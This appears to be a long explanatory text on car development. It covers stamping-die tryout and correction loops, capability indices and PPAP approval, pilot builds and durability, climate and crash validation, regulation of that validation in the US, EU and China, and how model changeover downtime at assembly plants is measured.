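Suppose a flange on the first panel is 3 mm out of place and each correction removes 60 percent of the remaining error. The flange is 1.2 mm out after one correction and 0.48 mm out after two, which is just within a tolerance of ±0.5 mm. If each correction removes only 30 percent, the toolmaker needs six. Better prediction can reduce the number of corrections, but each remaining one still takes time on the milling machine and the press.

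A shallow hollow in a hood's outer surface can be well within the dimensional tolerance and still distort reflections in the finished paint. Sheet metal can also pick up visible lines as it slides over an edge in the die. Toolmakers polish, weld or recut the affected areas of the die, but any of these changes can alter how the metal flows, so they have to check the panel's dimensions again.

Five rework loops in nine weeks, or nine in fourteen, take an average of 11 to 13 days each. Reducing them to one would save roughly seven to twelve weeks. Hammett and colleagues report that toolmakers needed only one loop for a cowl panel, which sits below the windshield, after they scanned its whole surface in three dimensions and used the scan to plan the correction. The method also depended on leaving harmless errors alone.

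The iteration counts date from 2008, and people do not all count the same thing. CAD News (2010) describes users of the stamping software AutoForm who cut the usual three or four correction loops to two and saved eight weeks. This implies at least four weeks per loop, so either these loops were much larger or some of the saving came from elsewhere. AutoForm's *Software for Manufacturing* describes a supplier that had sometimes needed more than ten loops. Both cases come from promotional material for the software, so they are weak evidence of what an ordinary toolmaker would save.

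### Measuring whether a process is good enough

One acceptable panel does not show that the next thousand will be acceptable. Engineers therefore measure a sample and compare its spread with the tolerance, using a capability index:

*Cpk = min(USL − mean, mean − LSL) / 3σ*

*USL* and *LSL* are the upper and lower specification limits, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual parts vary. The index is the distance from the mean to the nearer limit, divided by three standard deviations.

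Suppose a point on the hood's flange has a tolerance of ±0.5 mm and σ is 0.1 mm. If the mean is 0.1 mm too high, the nearer limit is 0.4 mm away and Cpk is 0.4 / 0.3, or 1.33. If toolmakers recenter the process, both limits are 0.5 mm away and Cpk rises to 1.67. If the measurements are normally distributed, recentering reduces the number of panels outside the limits from about 32 per million to fewer than one per million.

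A related index, Ppk, has the same formula but estimates σ from the overall variation in the data, including any drift. Cpk uses the short-term variation, as JMP's *Process Capability* explains. Suppose the hood's σ is 0.1 mm within each of three stamping runs, but the run means are 0.1 mm low, on target and 0.1 mm high. The overall σ is then about 0.13 mm. A Cpk based on variation within the runs would still be 1.67, but Ppk would fall to 1.29. The corresponding indices Cp and Pp depend only on the tolerance width and the spread, not on whether the mean is centered.

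Most suppliers take their threshold from the production part approval process (PPAP). The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American industry body, publishes the manual. *AIAG*, a catalog page from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), still lists the fourth edition, from 2006. *Generic requirements regarding capability study*, a post by vasileDR on a forum for quality engineers, cites that edition for an index above 1.67 in the initial study and gives 1.33 as the usual value for series production. The stricter initial value leaves room for variation that a short study misses. Even the perfectly centered hood falls just short of it, with an index of 0.5 / 0.3, or 1.667.

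AIAG and the German carmakers' association, VDA, published a joint manual on statistical process control in July 2026. AIAG's *International Cooperation for Higher Quality* (2026) announces uniform methods but gives no threshold. *Release of AIAG VDA SPC Manual 1st Edition*, by the certification company DQS, says the manual contains minimum values agreed by all global carmakers, though the release does not give them. It adds that suppliers must report Ppk when a process is not stable, and that each customer decides whether its suppliers have to use the manual. *A First Look at the AIAGVDA SPC Manual* (Vandenbemden, 2026), based on a draft, notes that the manual describes itself as a practical application guide. A supplier therefore still has to look for its threshold in the customer's requirements.

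### Acceptance at the toolmaker and at the plant

A carmaker accepts a die twice. Before shipping it, the toolmaker must produce approved panels on its own press. The plant then does the same on the home line, the press that will make the part in production. The second tryout is necessary because presses bend differently under load and the plant may use different settings and coils of metal.

Hammett and colleagues surveyed three North American carmakers and two die suppliers about both buyoffs. The carmakers' answers for their own panels differed widely:

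| | Carmaker 1 | Carmaker 2 | Carmaker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels measured at the toolmaker | 6 | 30 | 10 |
| Points that must be in tolerance there | More than 80% | 100% | More than 80% |
| Index required there | None | Pp above 1.33, mean within limits | Ppk above 1.33 |
| Panels measured at the plant | 9, from three runs | 30, from two runs | 30, from one run |
| Points that must be in tolerance there | 100% | 100% | 100% |
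| Index required there | Ppk above 1.33, after adjusting targets | Pp and Ppk above 1.33 | Pp and Ppk above 1.33 |
| Parts that needed an adjusted specification | About 90% | About 95% | About 95% |

None of the three carmakers followed the standard PPAP procedure, which Hammett and colleagues describe as measuring 100 parts from a run of 300 and requiring a Ppk above 1.67. They measured fewer because panels from one stamping run vary little. Their main problem is a mean that is consistently off target, which a handful of panels can reveal. They may also learn more from nine panels across three runs than from 100 in one run, since only separate runs show how much the result changes each time workers set up the dies.

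The last row of the table shows that carmakers usually changed a specification before they accepted a part. They could move the target to match the panels or widen the tolerance. For example, a hood flange that averages 0.3 mm too high, with a σ of 0.1 mm, has a Ppk of 0.2 / 0.3, or 0.67, and fails. If engineers find that the hood still fits the car and make the actual mean the new target, the Ppk of the same panels rises to 1.67 without any change to the die.

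To find out whether an error is harmless, engineers weld the off-target panels together and measure the assembly. Thin panels flex, so clamps and welds can correct an error or make it worse. Carmakers 1 and 3 used these trial assemblies to approve parts at the toolmaker, while carmaker 2 relied mainly on measuring each part in a fixture. Earlier research that Hammett and colleagues cite suggests that 40 to 60 percent of dimensions would need an adjusted specification to reach 1.67, and that most of the dimensions that miss this target do not harm the finished body.

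The two buyoffs also affect each other. Plants do not want to rework dies after delivery, so a toolmaker that expects the plant to insist that parts match the drawing has to keep correcting errors that the body could tolerate. Outside suppliers have even less freedom, because most must meet a Ppk of 1.67 on every point, while the carmakers accept 1.33 or less from themselves. The acceptance rules therefore account for part of the tryout time, and a carmaker can shorten tryout by deciding sooner which errors matter.

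### PPAP and the run-at-rate test

The production part approval process (PPAP) covers stampings and many other parts, such as headlamps and seat frames. Before a supplier delivers parts for production, it has to show the customer that its regular process makes conforming ones. The PPAP file has 18 elements, including the design records, an analysis of how the part and process might fail, a process control plan, measurements, material tests, the initial capability study and sample parts. The supplier signs a warrant covering the whole file, and the customer decides whether to approve it.

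German carmakers use a parallel procedure. VDA's *Quality Assurance of Supplies* (2026), a draft of the latest edition, requires suppliers to make the samples at the production site with production tools, qualified workers and the planned process. The customer and supplier agree on the capability requirements for each part, and an international standard applies if they set none. VDA QMC's *Project groups status* (2026) lists the final version as approved, with publication expected in August 2026.

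Much of a PPAP file is desk work that suppliers can prepare before the tools exist, but the measurements and samples have to wait for finished tools. Approval times also add up along the supply chain, because each company first needs approved parts from its own suppliers. If three companies in a chain each need two weeks to make samples, measure them and get a decision, the carmaker waits six weeks for the last approval.

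A supplier must also be able to make conforming parts quickly enough. In a run-at-rate test, the supplier operates its process at production speed and counts the good parts. General Motors' *Run at Rate gp9 Procedure* requires the test after PPAP approval and no later than eight weeks before production starts. The test normally runs for the daily hours the contract allows and covers good parts per hour, scrap and uptime. Ford uses a different order, with run-at-rate as the first phase of PPAP, according to the parts supplier Huf's instructions for Ford work.

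The test has to last for hours because a short run can miss the stoppages that reduce output. Suppose a supplier promises 4,000 hoods in an eight-hour shift and its press line stamps 600 an hour, or 4,800 a shift. If the line runs 85 percent of the time and 3 percent of the hoods are scrap, it produces 600 × 0.85 × 0.97, or about 495 good hoods an hour. That makes 3,958 in the shift, 42 too few. In its draft, VDA also asks the parties to plan for breaks, shift changes, maintenance and rework when they set up the test.

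Run-at-rate, like die tryout, is a process of trial and correction, but the correction may be to make a machine more reliable or change how workers load parts. It covers one supplier's process. The plant's own welding and assembly lines go through separate acceptance during installation.

### What a late design change costs

A design change made before anyone cuts steel mostly takes engineering time, but it can still cause a substantial delay. The Fabricator describes a customer who insisted on a part that the die shop considered impossible to form in six steps. When the customer finally accepted larger radii, the shop had not yet ordered materials, but it had used 65 percent of the time allowed for designing and building the die, and it finished six weeks late.

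If the design changes after the dies are cut, the toolmaker has to repeat physical work as well as design work. If a stylist moves a crease in the hood, for example, redesigning and simulating the dies takes two weeks, recutting them takes three, and each tryout loop takes 12 days, based on figures from Hammett and colleagues.

| When the change arrives | Work to add or repeat | Delay to the dies |
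|---|---|---|
| During die design | Redesign | 2 weeks |
| After machining | Redesign and recutting | 5 weeks |
| After four tryout loops | Redesign, recutting and four loops | About 12 weeks |

The first two durations are illustrative, and the 12-week figure is based on the assumption that nothing learned from the earlier panels still applies. A machine can cut the die down to a lower surface, but for a higher one toolmakers must first add metal by welding or fit a new insert, and a large change may require a new casting. Repeated recutting also removes material that keeps the die stiff, which is a particular concern with high-strength steel.

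The supplier then has to renew its approval. Huf lists a design change to an existing part among the events that require a new PPAP submission. VDA's draft lets the supplier reuse any documents that are still correct. When the supplier proposes the change, the draft gives the customer two weeks to give a first response.

Five weeks of rework on the hood dies would delay the pilot build by five weeks if those dies were the last tools to finish, but not if they had as much slack as the headlamp molds in the earlier example.

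### Starting earlier or cutting less

McKinsey estimates that Chinese carmakers save one to four months on tooling through two practices. It says they use computer models and virtual tests to settle a part's design sooner, so toolmaking can start earlier in the design cycle. They also make test parts with soft tools, such as polymer molds instead of metal ones.

**Soft tools.** Toolmakers can make soft tools much faster than hardened dies and, according to The Fabricator, can remelt some of the material afterward. Engineers get parts to test while the production dies are still being built. But AK Stamping's *State Of The Art Processes* gives soft tools a life of only about 1,000 strokes. A plant building 200,000 cars a year on 240 working days would wear one out in little more than a day. Engineers also learn little from soft-tool parts about springback in the final die, and the parts do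 not normally qualify as samples for production approval, so the carmaker still has to complete tryout on the hard dies.

A carmaker can also release the drawings for the parts whose tooling takes longest before it freezes the rest of the design. If the hood drawing goes out six weeks early and does not change, the hood dies are ready six weeks sooner. If it changes so much that the toolmaker has to start again at design freeze, the early work is wasted, but the program may be no later than if everyone had waited. Early release therefore mainly risks money. It risks a delay only if the toolmaker has lost its place at the foundry or tries to rescue a die that it should have scrapped.

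Releasing drawings early is less likely to save time on a whole body than on one panel. Suppose the pilot build needs 20 sets of dies, all equally slow to make, and each drawing has a 90 percent chance of staying unchanged. If the changes are independent, the chance that no drawing changes is 12 percent, and a single late set delays the build. Carmakers gain most by releasing early only the parts that take longest to make and are least likely to change.

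Toolmakers face a similar choice within one set of dies. They can cut the trimming and flanging dies from the computer model while they are still correcting the draw die. Or they can wait, scan a good drawn panel and cut the later dies to fit it, which reduces spotting. Hammett and colleagues found that one manufacturer routinely waited for the panel, while another avoided doing so because any delay to the draw die would hold up the rest.

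Carmakers such as Tesla have replaced groups of stamped underbody parts with single aluminum castings. This eliminates many dies and the fixtures for welding the parts together, so there are fewer tools to coordinate. But the carmaker then depends on one large, complex mold, which must be reworked for changes that would otherwise have affected only one small die. The casting can also distort as it cools, so it needs its own rounds of trial and correction. Outer panels such as the hood and doors still need stamping dies, and if those are the slowest tools in the program, the castings do not bring the pilot build forward.

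## Pilot builds and validation

Engineers start testing a car long before its production dies are ready. Their first test cars are engineering prototypes, which technicians assemble largely by hand from soft-tool parts. Pilot builds follow, first with parts from the production tools and then on the production line. Each batch is closer to the car customers will buy, but faults found in later batches cost more to correct.

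### Three kinds of build

Qiu Jincao, an official of a Chinese industry committee on car powertrains, roughly estimated how many test cars a program needs. His figures appear in *“速成车”是怎样造出来的？* ("How are quick-built cars made?") by Wu and Zhou (2026) of the news site Jiemian. He divided the cars into early, middle and late phases, which approximately match the three builds below. The months are illustrative and refer to the hatchback program.

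| Build | Vehicles | Starts | Faults it can reveal | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering prototypes | 30–60 | Month 24 | Weak structure, poor cooling, parts that touch | Freeze the design and order tools |
| Cars with production-tooled parts | 100–200 | Month 40 | Panels that fit badly, seals that leak | Approve the design and correct the tools |
| Cars from the production line | 300–500 | Month 48 | Bad welds, late deliveries, jobs that take too long | Start production |

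Engineering prototypes mainly expose design faults, which are shared by every car built to that design. For example, the first hot test will reveal a radiator that is too small. BMW builds these prototypes at a pilot plant in Munich, where 850 people work on up to six models at once. According to Seidel's *Exclusive insights at Research & Innovation Centre*, the plant expected to build as many as 100 prototypes of the iNEXT electric car before production began in 2021. Robots there X-ray whole cars so that engineers can inspect new types of joints without taking the body apart.

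Parts made with production tooling introduce manufacturing faults. A door seal that worked on a hand-fitted prototype may leak when the door comes from the production dies. Power Progress' *Volta Trucks starts pre-production of Zero electric CV* describes 25 electric trucks that Volta built after releasing the production-ready design. The company planned to use them for crash tests and hot- and cold-weather tests, and to start series production a year later.

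Building pilot cars on the production line tests the plant as well as the cars. BMW Group's *First pre-series vehicles for new BMW i3 roll off the assembly line* describes this stage in Munich, ahead of series production planned for the second half of 2026. The plant built only small numbers of cars, but every part had to arrive by its planned delivery route, and inspectors were approving the new equipment. Workers who had trained with augmented reality could practice on the real machines. Plant employees had assembled the test cars at BMW's research center until the new production areas were ready.

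Some faults appear only as the line speeds up. At ten cars an hour, each station has six minutes per car, so a worker who needs 75 seconds to connect a wiring harness causes no delay. At 60 cars an hour, the station has only 60 seconds, and the same job holds up the whole line.

Later builds also need more cars because they are meant to catch rarer faults. Suppose a connector is loose in one car in a hundred. The chance of at least one loose connector is about 40 percent in a build of 50 cars, 78 percent in a build of 150 and 98 percent in a build of 400. The calculation assumes that faults are independent. If all 400 connectors come from one good batch, the build provides little evidence about the next batch.

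Carmakers use different names for these builds. Volta's 25 trucks were "design verification prototypes", though the headline called them pre-production. The Christian Science Monitor's *Chevrolet Bolt EV pre-production cars now being built* uses "pre-production" for cars on General Motors' assembly line, where engineers were finishing tests of the plant's tools and processes. BMW calls that stage pre-series. Automotive Testing Technology International reported in May 2019 that Volkswagen had built more than 200 pre-production ID.3s, about seven months before production was due. Comparing such numbers requires knowing which tools made the parts and where workers assembled the cars.

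Chinese engineers often classify the work by purpose instead. Design validation (DV) checks whether the design meets its targets. Production validation (PV), which a car can fail even after passing DV, checks whether the real tools, materials and assembly methods produce the same result every time.

Test cars are expensive because the cost of special parts and temporary tools is spread over only a few vehicles. Qiu estimated that the materials for each early test car cost 20 to 50 times as much as those for a production car, falling to 10 to 25 times in the middle phase and 5 to 10 times in the last. At his vehicle numbers, the materials for all the test cars would cost as much as those for 3,100 to 13,000 production cars, or about 250 million to 1 billion yuan if the materials for a production car cost 80,000 yuan. That is consistent with the 400 to 800 million yuan ($56 million to $112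 million) that Qiu said test vehicles had cost in programs he had worked on. Some companies build more test cars. An executive at the Chinese carmaker Chery said one of its products took over 900 test cars and 6 million km of testing, or less than 7,000 km per car on average.

### What sets the length of each test

The main tests take time for different reasons, so no single method shortens them all.

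| Test | What engineers look for | What mainly sets its length |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Injury risk, structural failure, battery damage | Supply of prototypes, because each full crash destroys one |
| Durability | Cracks, wear, loose parts | Distance, plus restarts after failures |
| Corrosion | Rust, failed coatings and seals | Time in salt and humidity |
| Hot and cold climate | Starting, cooling, battery and seal problems | Seasons |
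| Emissions or range | Legal and advertised figures | Arrival of nearly final hardware and software |
| Software | Wrong or missing functions, conflicts between systems | Number of faults and repeat tests |

Engineers may wait weeks for a car suitable for crash testing, so they have to decide which impact speeds and directions to test with a real prototype and which to simulate. An emissions or range test takes hours or days on rollers, and the result counts only if the car closely matches the production version. BMW Group withheld consumption figures for the pre-series i3 for this reason.

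Laboratories can speed up corrosion with extra heat, salt and moisture, but too much may make metal or rubber fail in a way it never would on the road. Software testing is easier to speed up because many computers can run tests at once. An industry insider told Wu and Zhou that a company that develops its own hardware and software together, and tests them that way on benches, can save three to six months of later testing in cars. Programmers must still fix faults that appear only in a moving car. One software engineer said that driving more test distance reveals more of these faults, and that the team must reproduce, correct and retest each one.

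Simulation can also replace part of a physical test. Huxiu's *造车越来越快，监管开始追问时间省在哪里* ("Cars get faster to build, and regulators ask where the time was saved", 2026) retells an example from the magazine Caijing, in which a door handle needed 10,000 test cycles and the carmaker ran 2,000 physically and simulated the other 8,000. Assuming ten seconds per cycle, running those 8,000 physically would have taken about 22 hours on one machine. The time saved on one handle is small, but it adds up over many parts, temperatures and redesigns. If a spring would wear out on cycle 5,000, the physical test would end too early to find it, so the simulation has to represent wear correctly. Huxiu notes that the full test standard is unknown and that the split alone does not show that the company broke a rule.

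### A durability run

Carmakers do not drive a test car for its whole life. They use tracks with cobbles, potholes and twisted surfaces that damage a car faster than ordinary roads:

*days on track = design life / (severity × distance per day)*

If a hatchback has to last 240,000 km and each kilometre on the test track does as much damage as ten kilometres of normal use, the car has to cover 24,000 km on the track. At 800 km a day, the test takes 30 days.

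A failure can more than double the length of a 30-day test. If a suspension arm cracks on day 20, for example, engineers might need 28 days to find the cause, change the design and get a new arm. The new arm then has to complete its own 30 days, so it would pass on day 78. Testing of the rest of the car can continue with a temporary replacement, so a single failure need not restart the test for every part. But if the stronger arm transfers more force to the body, engineers have to test the body again too.

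Managers who plan for 30 days assume that nothing will break during the test. If one run in three fails, on average halfway through, and every repair takes 28 days, the expected length including repairs is 51.5 days. Testing more cars can reveal several weak parts at once, so that engineers can correct them together, but it does not shorten a successful run.

The factor of ten is an approximation. Fatigue damage in metal rises with a power of the load. If the exponent is 5, loads 58 percent higher do ten times the damage. For welded joints the exponent is often nearer 3, and the same loads do only about four times the damage. The 24,000 km would represent 240,000 km for a plain steel part but only 96,000 km for a weld. Rubber and plastic also age with heat and time, and a rough track hardly speeds up that aging. Engineers therefore combine track tests with separate tests of parts.

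### Waiting for winter

The length of a test that needs real winters depends on when the prototype is ready. A car that is ready at the start of December needs about 15 months to go through a winter, a summer and another winter. A car that is ready in March has to wait until December to begin, so it finishes 24 months after it was ready. A three-month delay to the prototype therefore delays the program by a year.

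Carmakers can avoid some of the wait for winter and summer weather by shipping cars to the other hemisphere or using climate chambers. But Qiu told Wu and Zhou that, after years of simulation and subsystem tests, his teams still found many component problems during two real winters and two real summers, and that climate chambers for whole cars could not reproduce many of them. He argued that most simulations deal with one operating condition at a time, whereas a car on the road is exposed to heat, vibration, flow and noise together. Wu and Zhou estimate that a program that tests through two winters and two summers, starting at the prototype stage, takes about three years or more.

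That figure applies to a car with a new battery, motor and electronic system. A car on a proven platform can reuse earlier data and mainly needs to test what has changed, which is one reason reused platforms save time in validation as well as in design.

### Self-certification and type approval

In the United States, carmakers certify for themselves that a model meets federal safety standards, and they don't need government approval of its safety before they start selling it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration later buys and tests some cars, and it can order a recall. For emissions, however, the Environmental Protection Agency must issue a certificate before the car goes on sale.

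Carmakers need type approval before they can sell a new model in the EU. A national authority approves the model after a designated testing organization carries out or witnesses the tests. Approval in one EU country is valid in all of them. The authority also checks that cars built later match the approved type.

Self-certification in the United States gives a carmaker more control over its schedule, but mistakes may lead to recalls. In Europe, the carmaker must have representative cars ready for the official tests, and a late design change may require an extension of the approval. A carmaker that sells the same model in both markets must satisfy both systems, so self-certification saves it little time if both launches depend on the same tests.

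China also requires approval before sale and is making validation part of that decision. Caixin's *China Sets Stricter Entry Rules to Rein In Rushed Car Launches* (2026) reported in January that the industry ministry had made reliability tests compulsory for new vehicles from January 1, 2027. The minimum distance is 30,000 km for combustion and hybrid cars and 15,000 km for battery-electric cars (Internet Info Agency, 2026). In July a standards committee proposed 30,000 km for battery-electric cars as well. In *Tougher road tests to raise NEV quality control* (Cao, 2026), Cui Dongshu of the China Passenger Car Association described the lower distance as temporary support for a young industry.

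At 800 km a day, the extra 15,000 km would take about 19 days, so the driving itself would add little delay to a program. The delay would be longer if the driving exposed faults that needed new parts. Company engineers told Wu and Zhou that they already test well beyond 30,000 km and regard the minimum as a way to keep out cars likely to develop serious problems within a year or two.

The year of weather tests that four ministries proposed in their October draft would have a larger effect. Yicai Global's *China Drafts Tighter Innovative Design, R&D Testing Rules for Cars* reports that companies would need several test cars, covering the main configurations. Carmakers would have to submit 51 more technical parameters and test key systems, including battery packs and driver assistance, themselves instead of relying on suppliers' reports. Global Times' *China proposes tougher vehicle designing,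 testing rules* (2026) reports that the ministries would reject models with poor tests or false data.

If a company needed six months to build representative test cars before the year of weather tests began, its program would take at least 18 months, however much computers sped up the rest of the work. Huxiu does not expect every model to launch a year later, because companies can reuse data from mature platforms and run other tests at the same time. Programs of 12 months for cars with new designs would be hard to reconcile with the proposed rule, which was still open for comment in mid-October.

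### Where official tests accept simulation

Under American law, a carmaker can choose how to satisfy itself that a car complies. It can rely on simulation if it has taken reasonable care, but the government's own compliance tests use real vehicles. EU law lets authorities accept simulation for listed requirements if the company has validated its model against physical tests. The Chinese draft would allow test chambers, simulation and off-season tests only where they are at least as effective as road tests. Gasgoo reports that companies would still have to drive real cars where several conditions interact and a laboratory cannot reproduce them.

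Euro NCAP, the European program that publishes star ratings for crash safety, has set out its conditions in more detail. It is a safety rater and cannot approve or ban a car. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Frontal Impact Protocol* (2026) divides the 40 points for frontal protection as follows:

| Frontal test, from January 2026 | Points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale crashes | 30 | 75% |
| Sled tests | 5 | 12.5% |
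| Simulations | 5 | 12.5% |

In a sled test, a machine jerks part of a car's interior with dummies in it, which reproduces the deceleration of a crash without destroying a whole car. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Virtual Testing Protocol* (2025) uses two such tests to check a carmaker's computer model of the car. The carmaker submits its simulation results at least two weeks before the sled tests, so it cannot fit them to the test results, and it is not allowed to alter the model afterward. If the simulation and test results disagree, Euro NCAP may allow another run with adjustments only to the dummy's position, the seat and belt positions, and the force of the crash.

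For each injury measure that reaches at least half its limit in the sled test, Euro NCAP calculates:

*error = |test result − simulated result| / limit*

A crash simulation's error must be below 30 percent of the limit for the value being measured. For an average-sized male dummy at 50 km/h, the chest-compression limit is 42 mm, so the simulation must differ from the measured value by less than 12.6 mm. The shapes of important sensor curves must also score above 0.5 on an international scale.

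Carmakers may separately submit predictions for the full-scale crashes, from simulations or their own tests, but the tolerance is much smaller than for the sled comparison. For the driver's chest in the offset crash, Euro NCAP uses the prediction in the rating only if it is within about 2 mm of the measurement. A model that meets only the wider sled margin can therefore be used for a small part of the score, but not in place of a full-scale crash test.

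The simulation procedure lets Euro NCAP assess occupants of different sizes at several speeds, which would take many more cars and dummies in a laboratory. It doesn't shorten development much, because the sled tests that validate a company's simulations must take place after type approval and use original parts. *Human Body Model Simulations in Frontal Impacts* (2026) explains that full points also require simulations with a digital human body, which Euro NCAP collects for research.

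Euro NCAP takes a similar approach to crash avoidance. Under its *Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), carmakers supply simulated results for selected scenarios, and Euro NCAP runs some of those scenarios with real cars to check the results.

### Do customers find the faults instead?

Carmakers that have shortened validation say they find faults sooner. Olivier Laik of Renault told Beardsley that validation takes up much of a conventional program, partly because cars are tested in several seasons, at different altitudes and in corrosive conditions. The Twingo team therefore corrected faults while these tests were still running.

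Correcting faults while a test is still running can save time without removing the test. Suppose a climate test lasts six months and a seal leaks in month two. A team that works in parallel can fit a new seal by the end of month three and still test it for three months, while a team that saves its corrections for the end starts work on the seal in month seven. If the leak appears in the last week of the test, both teams need extra time to check the new seal, and the company has to delay the launch or accept the risk.

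Ben Townsend of Thatcham Research, a British organization that tests cars for insurers, told S&P Global Mobility that he has seen Chinese companies respond to test results faster than European ones, especially on shielding, theft protection and ease of repair. They don't wait for the next facelift to make such changes. But he said nobody can quickly correct a structural fault, and that established companies lose time partly because one change can require new tests of safety, durability and legal compliance.

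Critics in China say some companies have skipped tests. Li Fenggang, who heads Beijing Hyundai, told an industry forum in July that some brands use customers as test drivers. He said certain parts go through either design validation or production validation, but not both. Wang Xianbin of Gasgoo's research institute said a 12-month program can leave suppliers three or four months to develop and verify a part. He argued that a company still running late after cutting everything else can only cut verification.

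Companies that cut back on validation rarely cancel a test. Wu and Zhou found that companies more often build fewer prototypes, try fewer batches of parts, cover fewer combinations of road and climate, or shorten the retest after a correction. Some start production validation before they have resolved faults from the previous stage. None of this would appear in a list of completed tests.

Both sides have a commercial interest in this debate. Mercedes-Benz and BMW ran advertisements about physical testing while they were losing customers to Chinese rivals that develop cars faster, and no company has described its own cars as rushed. Lu Fang, chairman of the Chinese brand Voyah, takes a middle position. He wants regulators to stop companies from selling cars that have not completed validation, but he argues that a short development program does not prove that a car is bad.

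China's industry ministry said in October that some manufacturers had rushed out new models without enough validation, according to AsiaOne's *China proposes stricter car design, testing rules* (2026). In August, regulators had told carmakers to submit recall plans for any defects they found in internal audits, as Mishra (2026) reported in *China orders carmakers to prepare recall plans*. These actions show official concern, but not how many cars are affected.

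Chinese and foreign brands together recalled 6.846 million vehicles in China in 2025, 61.6 percent of them for design faults, according to regulator data in Huxiu. Some defects are found only after years of use, and Huxiu warns that the figures do not show that faster development caused the recalls.

Economic Observer's *“速成车”引召回激增，监管升级筑牢安全底线* ("Rushed cars bring a surge in recalls") reports that domestic brands recalled 308,000 vehicles in the first half of 2026, up 681 percent from a year earlier. That implies only about 39,000 in the same period of 2025. Yicai Global reported in February that the electric-car maker Nio would recall more than 245,000 cars over a software issue. If the half-year total includes them, that recall makes up about four-fifths of it, and the rest is about 60 percent above the year-earlier total. Recalls across all brands totaled about 1.65 million vehicles, less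 than a quarter of the total for all of 2025.

A July recall fits the critics' argument better. Cao reports that Xpeng recalled more than 30,000 X9 minivans because their air springs could fail after use in heat and humidity, the kind of fault climate tests are meant to find. But the recall does not show whether Xpeng shortened those tests, or whether the fault would have appeared within a normal test period.

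Survey evidence points to a smaller change. In *中国新车开发周期缩短，安全性能否得到保障？* ("As China develops cars faster, can it ensure safety?"), the blogger Zheng (2026) cites a study by the research firm J.D. Power that found 231 problems per 100 new electric and hybrid cars in China, five more than in 2025, an increase of about 2 percent. About 70 percent of the problems concerned design rather than mechanical breakdowns, and early complaints about a confusing screen are weak evidence of how the car will last.

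The number of launches is also a poor guide to whether validation was rushed. An executive at BYD counted 542 new or updated models in China in the first five months of 2026. Wu and Zhou counted 238 in the ministry's catalog for the first half of the year, of which 65 were new model lines and the rest updates. An update may need two winters of testing if it changes the battery, but not if it only changes the grille. If the October draft takes effect, the ministry will receive validation records for new models and could compare them with later recalls.

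## What counts as changeover downtime

Once the pilot cars have passed their tests, the plant can stop building the old model and prepare its lines for the new one. Changeover downtime lasts until the plant builds saleable vehicles again, so building pilot cars during the stop does not end it. Plants also close for other reasons, sometimes in the same weeks, so closure dates rarely show how long the changeover took.

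Measured downtime also depends on whether it is counted in calendar days, working days or lost output. A changeover that starts on Friday night and finishes by Monday morning takes two calendar days but no ordinary working days. The plant loses output only if it had planned to run overtime that weekend.

### Why plants close

*Output Fluctuations at the Plant Level* (Bresnahan and Ramey, 1994) sorts temporary closures of American car plants into four groups. It leaves out permanent closures, which change a company's long-run capacity.

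| Reason for closure | What it includes | Changeover downtime? |
|---|---|---|
| Model changeover | Retooling for a new model or model year | Yes |
| Holiday | Holidays and vacations in the union contract | No |
| Inventory adjustment | Stops to reduce unsold stock | No |
| Supply disruption | Strikes, parts shortages, bad weather, fires, breakdowns | No |
| Permanent closure | The end of production at the plant | No |

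Some closures fit more than one row. A useful test is whether the plant would have built vehicles that day if the company had kept the old model. If headlamps for the new hatchback arrive two weeks late, those two weeks count as changeover downtime, because the plant could have kept building the old car. If a strike at a steel supplier would have stopped either model, the lost days do not count. A stop of more than a year, like the one at Ford's Louisville plant, counts if the company closed the plant to prepare for the new model. If a company shuts a plant for good and another buys it three years later, the idle years do not count.

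Most inventory closures are easy to recognize. General Motors closed five American plants for varying periods in January 2017, mainly to reduce an oversupply of sedans (Fortune, *Why General Motors Is Shutting Five U.S. Factories Next Month*, 2016). In 2026 it kept its Detroit electric-vehicle plant, Factory Zero, idle until April 13 because demand had weakened (Ellichipuram, *General Motors extends idle period at Detroit EV plant*, 2026).

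Planned maintenance is harder to classify because it fits none of the four groups. Ford attributed a one-week stop at its Kansas City plant to maintenance, according to Fortune (2016). By the test above, a week spent servicing old machines is not changeover downtime. But if crews also install fixtures for a new model that week, only the company knows which job kept the plant closed.

### Stopped plants, stopped lines and slower lines

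A plant with two assembly lines can change one over while the other keeps running. It can also run a line more slowly or cut one of its shifts. Suppose the hatchback plant has two lines that each build 500 cars a day, and the changeover affects production for ten working days.

| What the plant does for ten days | Plant downtime | Downtime on line A | Cars not built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops both lines | 10 days | 10 days | 10,000 |
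| Stops line A only | None | 10 days | 5,000 |
| Runs line A at half speed | None | None | 2,500 |

A company could truthfully report no plant downtime in the second case and no downtime at all in the third, though it lost thousands of cars in both. Lost output is therefore a fairer measure for comparing plants that change over by different methods. Slower output after a restart is a separate loss, counted as part of the launch curve.

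When a plant had two lines, Bresnahan and Ramey treated each as a separate plant, so a stop on the Corvette line in St. Louis did not count as a stop on the line beside it. They also recorded speeds and shifts separately from closures. In January 1975, for example, General Motors planned to cut its Lordstown plant in Ohio from two shifts to one, at 100 cars an hour. With eight-hour shifts, that would halve output from 1,600 cars a day to 800 without closing the plant.

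Companies often changed a line's speed while it was already shut down. In Bresnahan and Ramey's data, 57 percent of speed changes came in July or August or during a changeover closure. Some of these accompanied a new model, but others only raised or lowered capacity, so a closure labeled as a changeover could include work that the new car did not require.

### Fifty assembly lines from 1972 to 1983

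Bresnahan and Ramey followed 50 American assembly lines for 626 weeks. They took most of the closures, and the reasons for them, from weekly production reports in the trade paper *Automotive News*. They identified a few unreported closures by noticing that a model's output had fallen to zero. Their averages give more weight to plants that built more cars.

| Share of weeks | All closures | Without holidays |
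|---|---|---|
| Closed for at least one day | 24.8% | 11.5% |
| Closed for the whole week | 12.9% | 10.3% |

Changeovers accounted for 32.5 percent of closed days, slightly less than holidays at 34.7 percent. Inventory adjustments made up 25.5 percent and supply disruptions 7.2 percent.

These figures imply that changeovers closed each line for at least two weeks a year, though Bresnahan and Ramey give no yearly total. Lines closed for the whole week in 12.9 percent of weeks, which is 6.7 weeks a year, or about 34 working days. If changeovers caused 32.5 percent of those days, they closed the line for 11. Lines also closed for part of the week in another 11.9 percent of weeks, which adds at least six closed days a year. Applying the same percentage to those days raises the changeover total to about 13. As a rough check, the lines were in changeover for at least part of 5.5 percent of weeks,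 or 2.9 weeks a year.

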